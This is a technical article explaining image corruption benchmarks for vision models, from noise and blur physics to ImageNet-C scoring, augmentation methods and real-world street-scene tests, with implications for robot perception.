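# Image corruption benchmarks for vision models and what they show about robot perception

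## How camera images degrade and how benchmarks imitate it

An image corruption benchmark tests how well a computer vision system works when its input images are poor. Its builders take good photographs or simulated camera images and degrade them with darkness, blur, noise, lens flare, dirt or a blocked region. They then compare the system's results on the original and degraded images. The best-known benchmarks test image classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph. Researchers have since extended the method to street scenes, to models that answer questions about images, and to robots that navigate or handle objects.

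In this field, a corruption is a change to an image that imitates a camera, lens or lighting fault and isn't chosen to fool a particular model. A synthetic corruption is one that a program computes from a clean image, rather than one that a real camera captures in bad conditions. Most benchmarks use synthetic corruptions because they are easy to produce and repeat, and because each clean image already comes with a correct answer. But a robot has to act on images taken in real darkness and with real dirt on its lens. Whether a score on artificially degraded images predicts how reliably the robot will act depends partly on how closely the artificial faults resemble those of an actual camera.

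### From the scene to the pixel

Each family of corruption enters the image at a particular stage. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps: the camera receives light, the sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera's electronics process that signal, and the result becomes an image. Dividing the optical part further makes faults easier to locate and gives six stages: scene lighting, lens surface, lens, exposure, sensor and processing.

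Some image degradation happens before light reaches the camera. A dim corridor sends little light towards the camera, and no later stage can add more. Fog and smoke scatter the light on its way.

Rain, mud and dust settle on the lens surface. Spatter is the usual name for droplets or specks that hide or scatter part of the view, while a foreign object is something on or close to the lens that blocks one region of the image. Benchmark designers can imitate such effects by blending a second layer into the clean image:

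y = (1 − m) · x + m · o

Here x is the clean pixel, o is the colour of the layer, and m is the layer's opacity, from 0 to 1. Where m equals 1, the layer completely hides the scene. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of blending for fog, frost and snow as well as spatter in *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction*.

The lens itself can cause defocus blur and lens flare. Defocus blur occurs when the lens is focused at the wrong distance, so each point of the scene spreads into a small disc. Lens flare occurs when light from a bright source, such as a low sun, scatters or reflects inside the lens. Unlike dirt, which removes light, flare adds light to the image and washes out its dark parts.

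The exposure is the period during which the sensor collects light. If the camera or an object moves in that period, each moving point leaves a streak, which is called motion blur. In *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020) describe how photons release electrons in the sensor, circuits turn the electrons into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. Noise enters at each step. Software then reduces noise, balances colours and often compresses the file, and compression can leave blocky artefacts. Processing can improve a picture, but Baek and colleagues point out that the original electrical signal limits how much.

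Camera settings can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. Baek and colleagues displayed pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on a screen in a dark room. They photographed the screen while varying the ceiling lamps, the exposure time, the aperture (the size of the lens opening) and the ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting). ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, correctly classified 86.3% of the original files. With the lamps on, its accuracy on photographs of the same pictures ranged from 4.5% at the worst camera settings to 79.0% at the best.

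### Blur

A blurred pixel is a weighted average of the clean pixels around it. The grid of weights is the kernel, and applying the same kernel at every position in the image is a convolution:

y(u, v) = Σ k(i, j) · x(u − i, v − j)

The weights k add up to 1, so the image keeps its overall brightness. The kernel for defocus blur is a disc that gives every pixel within radius r the weight 1/(πr²) and every pixel outside it zero. The kernel for motion blur is a line of L pixels in the direction of motion, each with the weight 1/L. Some benchmarks give more weight to the middle of the line.

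A camera turning at 90° per second rotates 1.8° during a 20-millisecond exposure (90 × 0.02). If its focal length is 600 pixels, a point at the centre of the image blurs into a line about 19 pixels long (600 × tan 1.8°). That is a long streak for an object only 30 or 40 pixels wide. *A Shape-Aware Total Body Photography System for In-focus Surface Coverage Optimization* (2025) describes a medical camera that circles a patient at up to 9° per second with an exposure of 1/500 second. It turns at most 0.018° per picture, a hundredth of the angle in the first example, and its designers judged motion blur negligible.

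Using a single line kernel for the whole image is an approximation, because real motion blur varies across the image. When a camera turns sideways, points far from the centre move further across the image. In the example above, the streak at the left and right edges of a picture 640 pixels wide would be about 24 pixels long. When a camera slides sideways, near objects blur more than far ones. At one metre per second and the same exposure, an object one metre away smears by 12 pixels and an object five metres away by 2.4. One more faithful method, used in the robotics camera simulator *DiffPhysCam* (2025), adds up the light that reaches each pixel over the exposure time, so near and far objects blur differently.

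### Noise

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is √N. This is photon noise, also known as shot noise, and it would be present even in a perfect sensor. The circuits add read noise with a standard deviation σ, which does not depend on the light. Independent noise sources add as squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio is:

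SNR = N / √(N + σ²)

If each photon releases one electron and read noise is 2 electrons, a pixel with 100 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100/√104, or about 9.8. A pixel with 4 photons has a ratio of 4/√8, or about 1.4, so its random error is about 70% as large as the signal. Without read noise the ratios would be 10 and 2, so read noise lowers the bright pixel's ratio by about 2% and the dark pixel's by about 29%. Raising the ISO does not fix the dark pixel's low ratio, because it amplifies the photon noise along with the signal.

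The formula leaves out some sources of noise. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) uses the same two main terms but adds banding across rows of pixels and the converter's rounding error. Wei and colleagues found that real read noise has more extreme values than the usual bell curve predicts. To test whether such details matter, they trained programs to clean up very dark photographs. On pictures that needed brightening 300 times, a program trained with simple Gaussian noise reached 30.99 decibels, on a scale where higher means closer to a well-exposed reference photograph. Training with their full noise model gave 36.30, almost the same as the 36.29 from training on real pairs of photographs. This suggests that synthetic noise can substitute for real noise if the sensor is modelled carefully.

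Many corruption benchmarks are cruder than this. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for programs that estimate motion between video frames. Its "low light" corruption subtracts a fixed amount of brightness from every pixel and adds no noise. Photon noise is a separate corruption, equivalent to 60 photons for a white pixel in the mildest setting and 3 in the worst. On a dark street, a real camera's images are both dark and noisy. A system could do well on the benchmark's darkened images just by compensating for brightness, which would be of limited use at night.

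### The trade between noise and motion blur

The obvious remedy for too few photons is a longer exposure. For a moving robot this has a cost, which the two worked examples make visible when combined. Take the same turning camera in a scene so dim that each pixel collects 4 photons in 20 milliseconds:

| Exposure | Photons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio | Smear at image centre |
|---|---|---|---|
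| 5 ms | 1 | 0.4 | 5 pixels |
| 20 ms | 4 | 1.4 | 19 pixels |
| 100 ms | 20 | 4.1 | 95 pixels |
| 500 ms | 100 | 9.8 | 600 pixels |

None of these settings gives a good picture. Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*, call noise and blur "dual corruptions" because reducing one increases the other. They used exposures of 16 to 100 milliseconds to capture moving objects in a nearly dark room, so the exposures in the table are plausible. A wider aperture also reduces noise by gathering more light, but it adds defocus blur because it narrows the range of distances in focus.

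Splitting one long exposure into several short ones helps only partly, because each additional frame adds its own read noise. *Quanta Burst Photography* (2020) weighs this added noise against the reduction in blur. With the figures used here, dividing 100 photons among four frames and then summing the frames lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.8 to 9.3. Doing the same with 4 photons lowers it from 1.4 to 0.9, so the method works less well in dim light, which is where a robot most needs it.

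Goyal and colleagues also measured how noise and blur together affect recognition. They simulated four exposures of bird photographs, from noisy and fairly sharp to cleaner and heavily blurred. A classifier trained only on clean photographs named the species correctly in just 6.1% of cases at its best exposure. Training on degraded images raised this to 41.2%. Combining the answers from all four exposures raised it to 55.3%, evidently because different exposures preserved different information about the bird.

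Real corruptions tend to occur together, but benchmarks usually apply them one at a time. Results from Xu and colleagues don't support estimating the combined effect by adding up the separate ones. They tested combinations on programs that track a camera's position from its own video. For one program, GO-SLAM, the average position error was 0.4 centimetres on clean video and 9.5 centimetres under a single corruption. Snow and motion blur together raised it to 51 centimetres. Adding noise raised it to 62, but then adding JPEG compression lowered it to 36. The error of a second program, SplaTAM-S, stayed at about one centimetre throughout the same sequence. The study covers a single simulated room, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

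### How a corruption benchmark is built

Benchmark designers start with a clean test set of images with known correct answers. A system's score on these images is its clean performance. The designers then write corruption functions, each of which degrades a clean image without changing its correct answer. A good function includes some randomness. For example, the fog corruption in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives every image its own fog pattern.

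Each function has a strength setting called severity, often with five steps from 1 (mild) to 5 (worst). For defocus blur, Yi and colleagues use discs with radii of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels, so the smallest disc covers about 28 pixels and the largest about 314. The steps are set by convention and are not matched across corruptions, so blur and noise at severity 3 need not be equally damaging. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scales, and checked only that each corruption gets stronger from step to step. A finding that a model handles fog better than blur therefore depends partly on how strong the benchmark's designers chose to make the fog.

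The benchmark also has a rule that developers should not train a system on the test corruptions, because its score would then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar faults. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow other kinds of image alteration in training and supply four extra corruptions, including spatter, for development. The rule only works if developers disclose what they trained on.

An adversarial attack is a change to an image, usually a small one, that an attacker calculates to make a particular model fail, so it tests the model's worst case. A corruption, by contrast, does not depend on the model, and corruption benchmarks usually measure average performance over many corruptions.

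Designers report the results in several ways. Absolute performance is the score on the corrupted images. Retention is that score divided by the same system's score on clean images. The worst case is the lowest score over all corruptions, or over all severities. These measures can rank systems differently. A system that falls from 90% to 60% retains 67% of its performance, while one that falls from 70% to 56% retains 80%, even though the first is still right more often. Retention also misleads when scores fall close to chance. On questions with four possible answers, a system that drops from 50% to 25% retains half its performance but now does no better than guessing. ImageNet-C, the benchmark most others copy, uses the mean corruption error, which divides a model's errors by those of an older model.

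None of these measures shows by itself that an improvement will carry over to a real camera. Baek and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, using both the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C and their own photographs of the screen. With basic training, the model scored 85.8% on clean images, 51.0% on the synthetic corruptions and 49.6% on the photographs. Adding two strong methods of altering training images by computer raised accuracy on the synthetic corruptions to 57.4% and retention from 59% to 67%, but accuracy on the photographs fell to 49.1%. When they instead mixed real photographs from the same studio into the basic training, accuracy on the photographs rose to 55.8%, while accuracy on the synthetic corruptions rose only to 51.8%.

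This weakens the case for reading a benchmark score as a forecast. The experiment also has limitations, since it tested only one classifier and used a glowing screen rather than solid objects under a lamp. The successor dataset in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) addresses the second limitation with 192,000 captures of objects that do not emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these objects as printed pictures, captured under six lighting conditions instead of the original two.

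### Scoring a robot that moves

The tests described so far are static. The system gives one answer per image, the test scores it, and the answer doesn't affect the next image. Closed-loop tests need different scores because each action changes what the camera records next, so errors can build up or the robot can correct them.

The simplest measure is the success rate (SR), the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. For navigation, completing the task normally means stopping close enough to the goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommend a limit of twice the robot's body width and require the robot to signal that it has finished, so that passing the goal does not count. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical limit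 for robots that follow spoken or written directions. Success rates from tests with different limits are not comparable.

Anderson and colleagues also introduced SPL, or success weighted by path length, which gives less credit for a roundabout route:

SPL = (1/n) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The sum runs over n attempts. Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. SPL is 0.5 both for a robot that succeeds half the time by the shortest route and for one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. A robot that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.25. Reporting SR beside SPL separates these cases, which is useful because a corrupted image may make a robot fail or only make it take a longer route. Neither score measures hesitation. *Success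 Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that SPL does not penalise pausing or turning on the spot, and a robot with a dirty lens may well do both often.

A static test score can overstate or understate how well a robot performs in closed loop. A vision system that is wrong on 2% of images scores 98% on a static test. If a robot using it makes 100 decisions on the way to a goal, and the errors are independent and each one ruins the attempt, the robot succeeds 0.98¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 13%. If it can recover from every error, it may succeed nearly always. An early mistake can also bring the robot to a place unlike anything in its training, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. But a moving robot gets several views of the same object and may recognise at one metre what it missed at five. Extra views help less when the fault moves with the camera. A speck of mud, for example,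 stays in the same part of every frame, so the errors it causes tend to repeat.

*Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) reports a test in which a program recognised places along a route from images with simulated exposures of up to 10 seconds. Recognition held up surprisingly well, but at exposures of one second or more, the program's matches lagged behind the true position. The lag grew with the exposure, because a long exposure averages over places the camera has already passed. A static test with a generous tolerance would count many of those matches as correct, but a vehicle that steered by them could turn too late.

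## ImageNet-C, the benchmark most others copy

ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, is a static test for image classifiers. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which cover 1,000 object classes. That gives 75 corrupted versions of the set, or 3.75 million images. Later benchmarks for other tasks have reused its corruptions, severity steps or scoring method, so its gaps matter beyond image classification.

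### The corruptions, and what is missing

The corruptions fall into four groups, and each group has one of the four extras for development.

| Group | Main set | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

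Impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as bit errors can. Frosted glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving rapidly towards an object, and an elastic transformation stretches or contracts small regions of the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise researchers to download the finished images instead of running the code themselves, so that everyone tests on the same files.

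The "brightness" corruption can only brighten an image, so it doesn't test dark scenes. The paper says only that brightness varies with daylight, but an adapted copy of the code in yamle, a software library, shows the method. The function converts the image to a format that stores each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 1. It then adds 0.1 at severity 1, rising to 0.5 at severity 5, and caps the result at 1.

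No other corruption in the main set reproduces the darkness of a low-light scene. The contrast function pulls every pixel towards the image's average colour, which leaves the overall brightness roughly unchanged. Shot noise imitates the grain of a picture taken with very few photons, but it also roughly preserves brightness. ImageNet-C therefore includes the noise of a dark scene but not the darkness, the reverse of Yi and colleagues' "low light" corruption.

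The set also has no lens flare and no corruption that completely blocks one region of the image. Frost comes closest to a blocked lens, but it blends a photograph of ice crystals over the whole picture and leaves much of the scene visible. Spatter is one of the extra corruptions, which don't count towards the main score. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives glare as a possible example of a fault that could make a driving system fail despite good scores on the common benchmarks, and ImageNet-C would not reveal that weakness.

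### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich do not simply average the error rates. They divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

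A second measure looks at how much worse a model gets. It subtracts the error rate on clean images before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

Motion blur, which every moving robot has to deal with, is a useful example of how the scores are calculated. AlexNet's error rate is 43.5% on clean images and averages 78.6% over the five severities of motion blur. ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% on clean images and a corruption error of 78% for motion blur, so its average error rate on blurred images is 0.78 × 78.6, or 61.3%. Motion blur therefore raises AlexNet's error rate by 35.1 points (78.6 − 43.5) and ResNet-50's by 37.4 points (61.3 − 23.9). The relative corruption error is 37.4 / 35.1, or 107%, which means that blur raises ResNet-50's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's,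 even though ResNet-50 is still clearly more accurate on blurred images.

The same happens in the overall scores:

| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

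A model can improve its mCE just by classifying images more accurately overall. Suppose a new model's error rate is 20 points lower than AlexNet's both on clean images and under motion blur. Its corruption error is 75 (58.6 / 78.6), compared with 100 for AlexNet, but its relative corruption error is still 100. If the clean error falls by more than the error under corruption, the relative score gets worse while the mCE still improves, as happened with VGG-19. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, and that most of the gain in mCE came from better accuracy. The last two rows of the table are exceptions. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones.

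That conclusion depends on counting the percentage points of accuracy lost. Under motion blur, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 21.4%, so it keeps 38% of its original accuracy. ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to 38.7%, so it keeps 51%. Measured by the share of accuracy kept, robustness improved substantially. The relative mCE favors AlexNet because it had fewer correct answers to lose. The plain error rate is a better first guide than either measure to how often a robot's vision will fail.

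The mCE is also easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images, based on the 39.2% accuracy that Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet is wrong on 56.5% of brightened images and 92.3% of images with impulse noise, so one extra point of error on brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline model would do, but a different one would change these weights and could change how models rank.

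### Stability across frames

The companion dataset, ImageNet-P, tests whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer as an image changes slightly. Each test image becomes a short video of more than 30 frames. In one type of video the picture slides sideways by a pixel at a time, and in others it rotates, changes size or gets brighter. There are ten such perturbations. The score is the flip probability, the chance that the model's answer changes from one frame to the next:

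FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)]

Here m is the number of videos, n is the number of frames in each, f(xⱼ) is the model's prediction for frame j, and the bracket equals 1 when two neighbouring predictions differ and 0 otherwise. The frames in the noise videos have no time order, so each is compared with the clean first frame. Dividing the model's flip probability by AlexNet's for each perturbation and averaging over all ten gives the mean flip rate (mFR).

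ResNet-18's prediction changed between 15.6% of neighbouring frames when the image slowly changed size. Over 30 steps, that is nearly five changes for the same object. A robot that acted on each prediction separately could keep treating the object in front of it as different things.

ImageNet-P is closer to a robot's video than ImageNet-C is, but it is still a static test. It also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a perfect flip rate.

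### Training on altered images

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried cleaning up images before classifying them. A standard noise-removal program raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect the program also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise. Adjusting local contrast worked better but only lowered the mCE to 74.5.

Altering the training images has brought larger gains. The best-known method is AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *AugMix*. For each training image, a program picks between one and three simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them in sequence. It does this three times, starting from the original each time. It then averages the three results with random weights w and blends the average with the original:

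x_mix = m · x + (1 − m) · Σᵢ wᵢ · chainᵢ(x)

The number m is also random, between 0 and 1. The model trains on the original image and two such mixtures, with a penalty if its predicted probabilities for the three versions differ.

With this training, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 80.6 to 68.4 and its mean flip rate from 57.2 to 37.4. Its error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. A separate experiment tested the parts of the method on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with tiny images in ten classes. Standard training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Random operations alone lowered it to 17.0%, mixing to 13.1%, and mixing with the penalty to 11.2%.

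The ResNet-50 in this study had a baseline mCE of 80.6, compared with 76.7 for Hendrycks and Dietterich's, although both misclassified 23.9% of clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard also lists AugMix at 65.3 instead of 68.4. A gap of three or four points between models from different studies is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Fitting the list of corruptions

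AugMix obeys the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions. It leaves out every operation that might overlap with them, including noise, blur and changes to brightness and contrast. Mintun and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because an allowed operation can have nearly the same effect as a forbidden one. For example, sideways-shifted copies of an image, overlaid on one another, look much like motion blur. In their first experiment, models trained on overlaid geometric changes did much better on motion-blurred images than a model trained on clean ones, while models trained on overlaid colour changes did no better. This fits the AugMix results, in which the corruption error for motion blur fell from 84 to 66, one of the largest improvements.

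To test the idea more widely, they needed to measure how similar two alterations are. They passed images through a trained classifier and recorded how each alteration shifted the classifier's internal features on average, f(t). For a training method that can produce many alterations a, they took the distance from a corruption c to the closest one:

MSD = minₐ ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

The closest alteration matters more than the average one because a model can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained models on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

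They then compared 512 training methods on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions. Methods that produced something resembling the test corruption usually did better on it.

If gains depend on resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and chose severities that made the new set about as hard as ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 with standard training. The table gives average error rates, not divided by AlexNet's.

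| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C. But Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square of each training image, and Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. On the new set, Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its ImageNet-C gain, while AugMix kept more than half.

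The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Five models that were robust for other reasons, such as their design or the amount of training data, showed no consistent drop. But each method's result depends on which corruptions are included. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment (57.3%) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) would have been about level with standard training (57.4%), and AugMix would have been at 54.3%.

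One of those two, checkerboard, hides parts of the image, so it resembles a blocked lens more than any corruption in the main set does. AutoAugment did best on it, lowering the error from 49.4% with standard training to 43.8%. Mintun and colleagues suggest this is because AutoAugment's geometric operations leave empty areas in the training images. DeepAugment with AugMix, the strongest method overall, had an error of 49.8%, slightly worse than standard training. A robot developer who picked a training method by its ImageNet-C score could end up with no protection against a partly covered camera.

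The four extra corruptions don't solve this problem either. Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15 to show whether a model handles something unfamiliar. They also think this similarity could explain why studies disagree on whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real photographs.

### Adapting while the robot works

ImageNet-C tests a model on each image as if the model had never encountered that corruption before. Schneider and colleagues object that this is often too strict. A car in a sandstorm captures thousands of images with the same corruption, and its vision model could adapt to them without labels.

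Their method uses a standard part of many networks called batch normalisation. During training, the network records the mean and variance of each internal feature. Later it subtracts that mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that the next layer always receives numbers in a familiar range. Corrupted images shift the features, and the recorded values no longer fit. The remedy is to measure the values again on the corrupted images and combine them with the old ones:

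μ = (N / (N + n)) · μ_train + (n / (N + n)) · μ_test

Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how much weight the training values get. The variance works the same way. With N at 16, one new image gets a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, and eight images together get a third.

The method lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4 with a single image, to 65.0 with eight, and to 62.2 with the full set of 50,000. The network learned nothing new about objects, so much of its original weakness apparently came from outdated statistics. The method also worked in combination with other remedies, lowering the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4.

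A robot might not get the same gain, because Schneider and colleagues measured the statistics on varied photographs that shared one corruption at one severity. Consecutive frames from a robot in a corridor all show the corridor, so the new statistics could partly describe the corridor rather than the corruption. The gain also disappeared in models with much more training data. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7. The same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3.

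*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found a small gain from adaptation, using a different method on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 25.7% to 26.3%. Accuracy varied widely between types of corruption. Without adaptation, CLIP was right on 55.0% of brightened images but only 13.0% of those with Gaussian noise.

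### The link to adversarial attacks

Evidence is mixed on whether defences against adversarial attacks, which also change an image, help with corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already bypassed. It still reduced the mean flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

Adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacked images, gave a less encouraging result in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. They averaged four networks on the CIFAR-10 datasets:

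| Training | Clean error | Error under corruption | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Adversarial training made the model's predictions much steadier, but it barely reduced errors on corrupted images and tripled errors on clean ones. The gap between clean and corrupted performance narrowed from 23.6 points to 9.9, so the method would score well on a relative measure, even though a robot using it would make more mistakes in good conditions and almost as many in bad ones. A defence that works against adversarial attacks may not protect against dirt or blur, so it has to be tested on corrupted images separately.

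### Where current models stand

The ResNet-50 scores above are out of date. The newest methods on Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard are from 2021, and the best of them has an mCE of 53.6. Strong image models have since achieved much lower mCEs.

*DINOv3* (2025) introduces a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from images without human labels. Its developers kept the model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, using clean ImageNet images. It scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. That is less than a third of ResNet-50's score, whether measured as mCE (76.7) or as plain error rate (about 61). Part of the difference may come from higher-resolution input, because DINOv3 used images 512 pixels wide and the ResNet-50 leaderboard uses 224.

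Two other large models in the same comparison did worse than DINOv3 on ImageNet-C, despite being slightly more accurate on clean images. DINOv3 was right on 88.4% of clean images. SigLIP 2 was right on 89.1% but scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C, and PEcore was right on 89.3% but scored 22.7. A developer choosing between them for a robot could use the corruption scores to distinguish models with similar clean accuracy, but the robot's computer would also have to be able to run a model of that size.

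These scores are a less clear guide to how models handle unfamiliar faults. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models handle something new. Models now train on huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score could mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar images, or only that it has seen these corruptions before.

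Li and colleagues built a replacement for ImageNet-C with six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. To check that these were less familiar than ImageNet-C's distortions, they compared the features of both test sets with those of LAION, a large collection of web images. ImageNet-C's distance from LAION was about 40, and the new set's was about 70. Strong models had similar scores on a version of ImageNet-C with only 16 broad classes, but their scores on the new set varied widely. The researchers also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants.

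At severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C, the object is sometimes no longer visible. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering what image models represent, leaves out severity 5 for this reason. Errors on such images may reflect missing information more than a weakness in the model. Averages that include severity 5 are also not comparable with averages that leave it out.

Whether a model has already seen a type of corruption in training matters less for a robot than for research on generalisation. If a model handles motion blur well because it has seen millions of blurred photographs, the robot still benefits. Faults that are rare in web images are harder, and the new distortions are only a partial guide to them. One of them, called stickers, pastes patches of other images over the object, which comes closer to a blocked view than anything in ImageNet-C. But a thumb or a lump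 of mud on a lens makes a large, blurred patch that is always in the same place, unlike the sharp, colourful, scattered stickers.

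## Street scenes at night and in bad weather: synthetic tests against real photographs

One way to check a synthetic benchmark is to test the same models on real photographs taken in bad conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this for street scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They scored a range of models on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C and on photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average synthetic score is a fair guide to which model will do better in bad conditions, but it doesn't show how well any model will do, and the test provides little evidence about night. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy.

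### Labelling every pixel

The models perform semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a label such as road, car or pedestrian. A driving system can use the labels to work out where the free road ends or a person is standing.

The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a single class, the intersection over union is:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the model gave the label correctly, FP the number it gave the label incorrectly, and FN the number it missed. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels, and the model labels 1,000 pixels as pedestrian but gets only 700 of them right. The IoU is 700 / (700 + 300 + 300), or about 54%.

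The mIoU averages the scores for each class equally, so pedestrians count as much as the road. Pixel accuracy would hide many dangerous errors. If pedestrians cover 1% of the pixels, a model that misses all of them loses only one percentage point.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 labelled photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. For the synthetic test, they corrupted the 500 Cityscapes validation images at severity 3 only, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. For the test on real photographs, they used the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), which shows similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

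The paper doesn't state how many models were tested, but it lists 26 combinations of backbone and architecture trained on Cityscapes. The backbone extracts features from the image, and the architecture turns them into labels. Some combinations appear twice in the results because the researchers tested them at two image sizes. The oldest model is U-Net, from 2015, and the newest are versions of InternImage, from 2023.

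The models were chosen deliberately rather than at random. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a companion benchmark, reports that testing every model would have taken too much computation, so its developers picked prominent methods from mmsegmentation, a public software library, and aimed for a broad spread of backbones. A broad spread is useful for a survey, but it also tends to raise correlations, because very weak and very strong models are easy to rank.

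### How well the two tests agreed

The Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line exactly and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The paper gives no margins of error, so the last column below shows an approximate 95% range, calculated with the standard formula and assuming the 26 models are independent.

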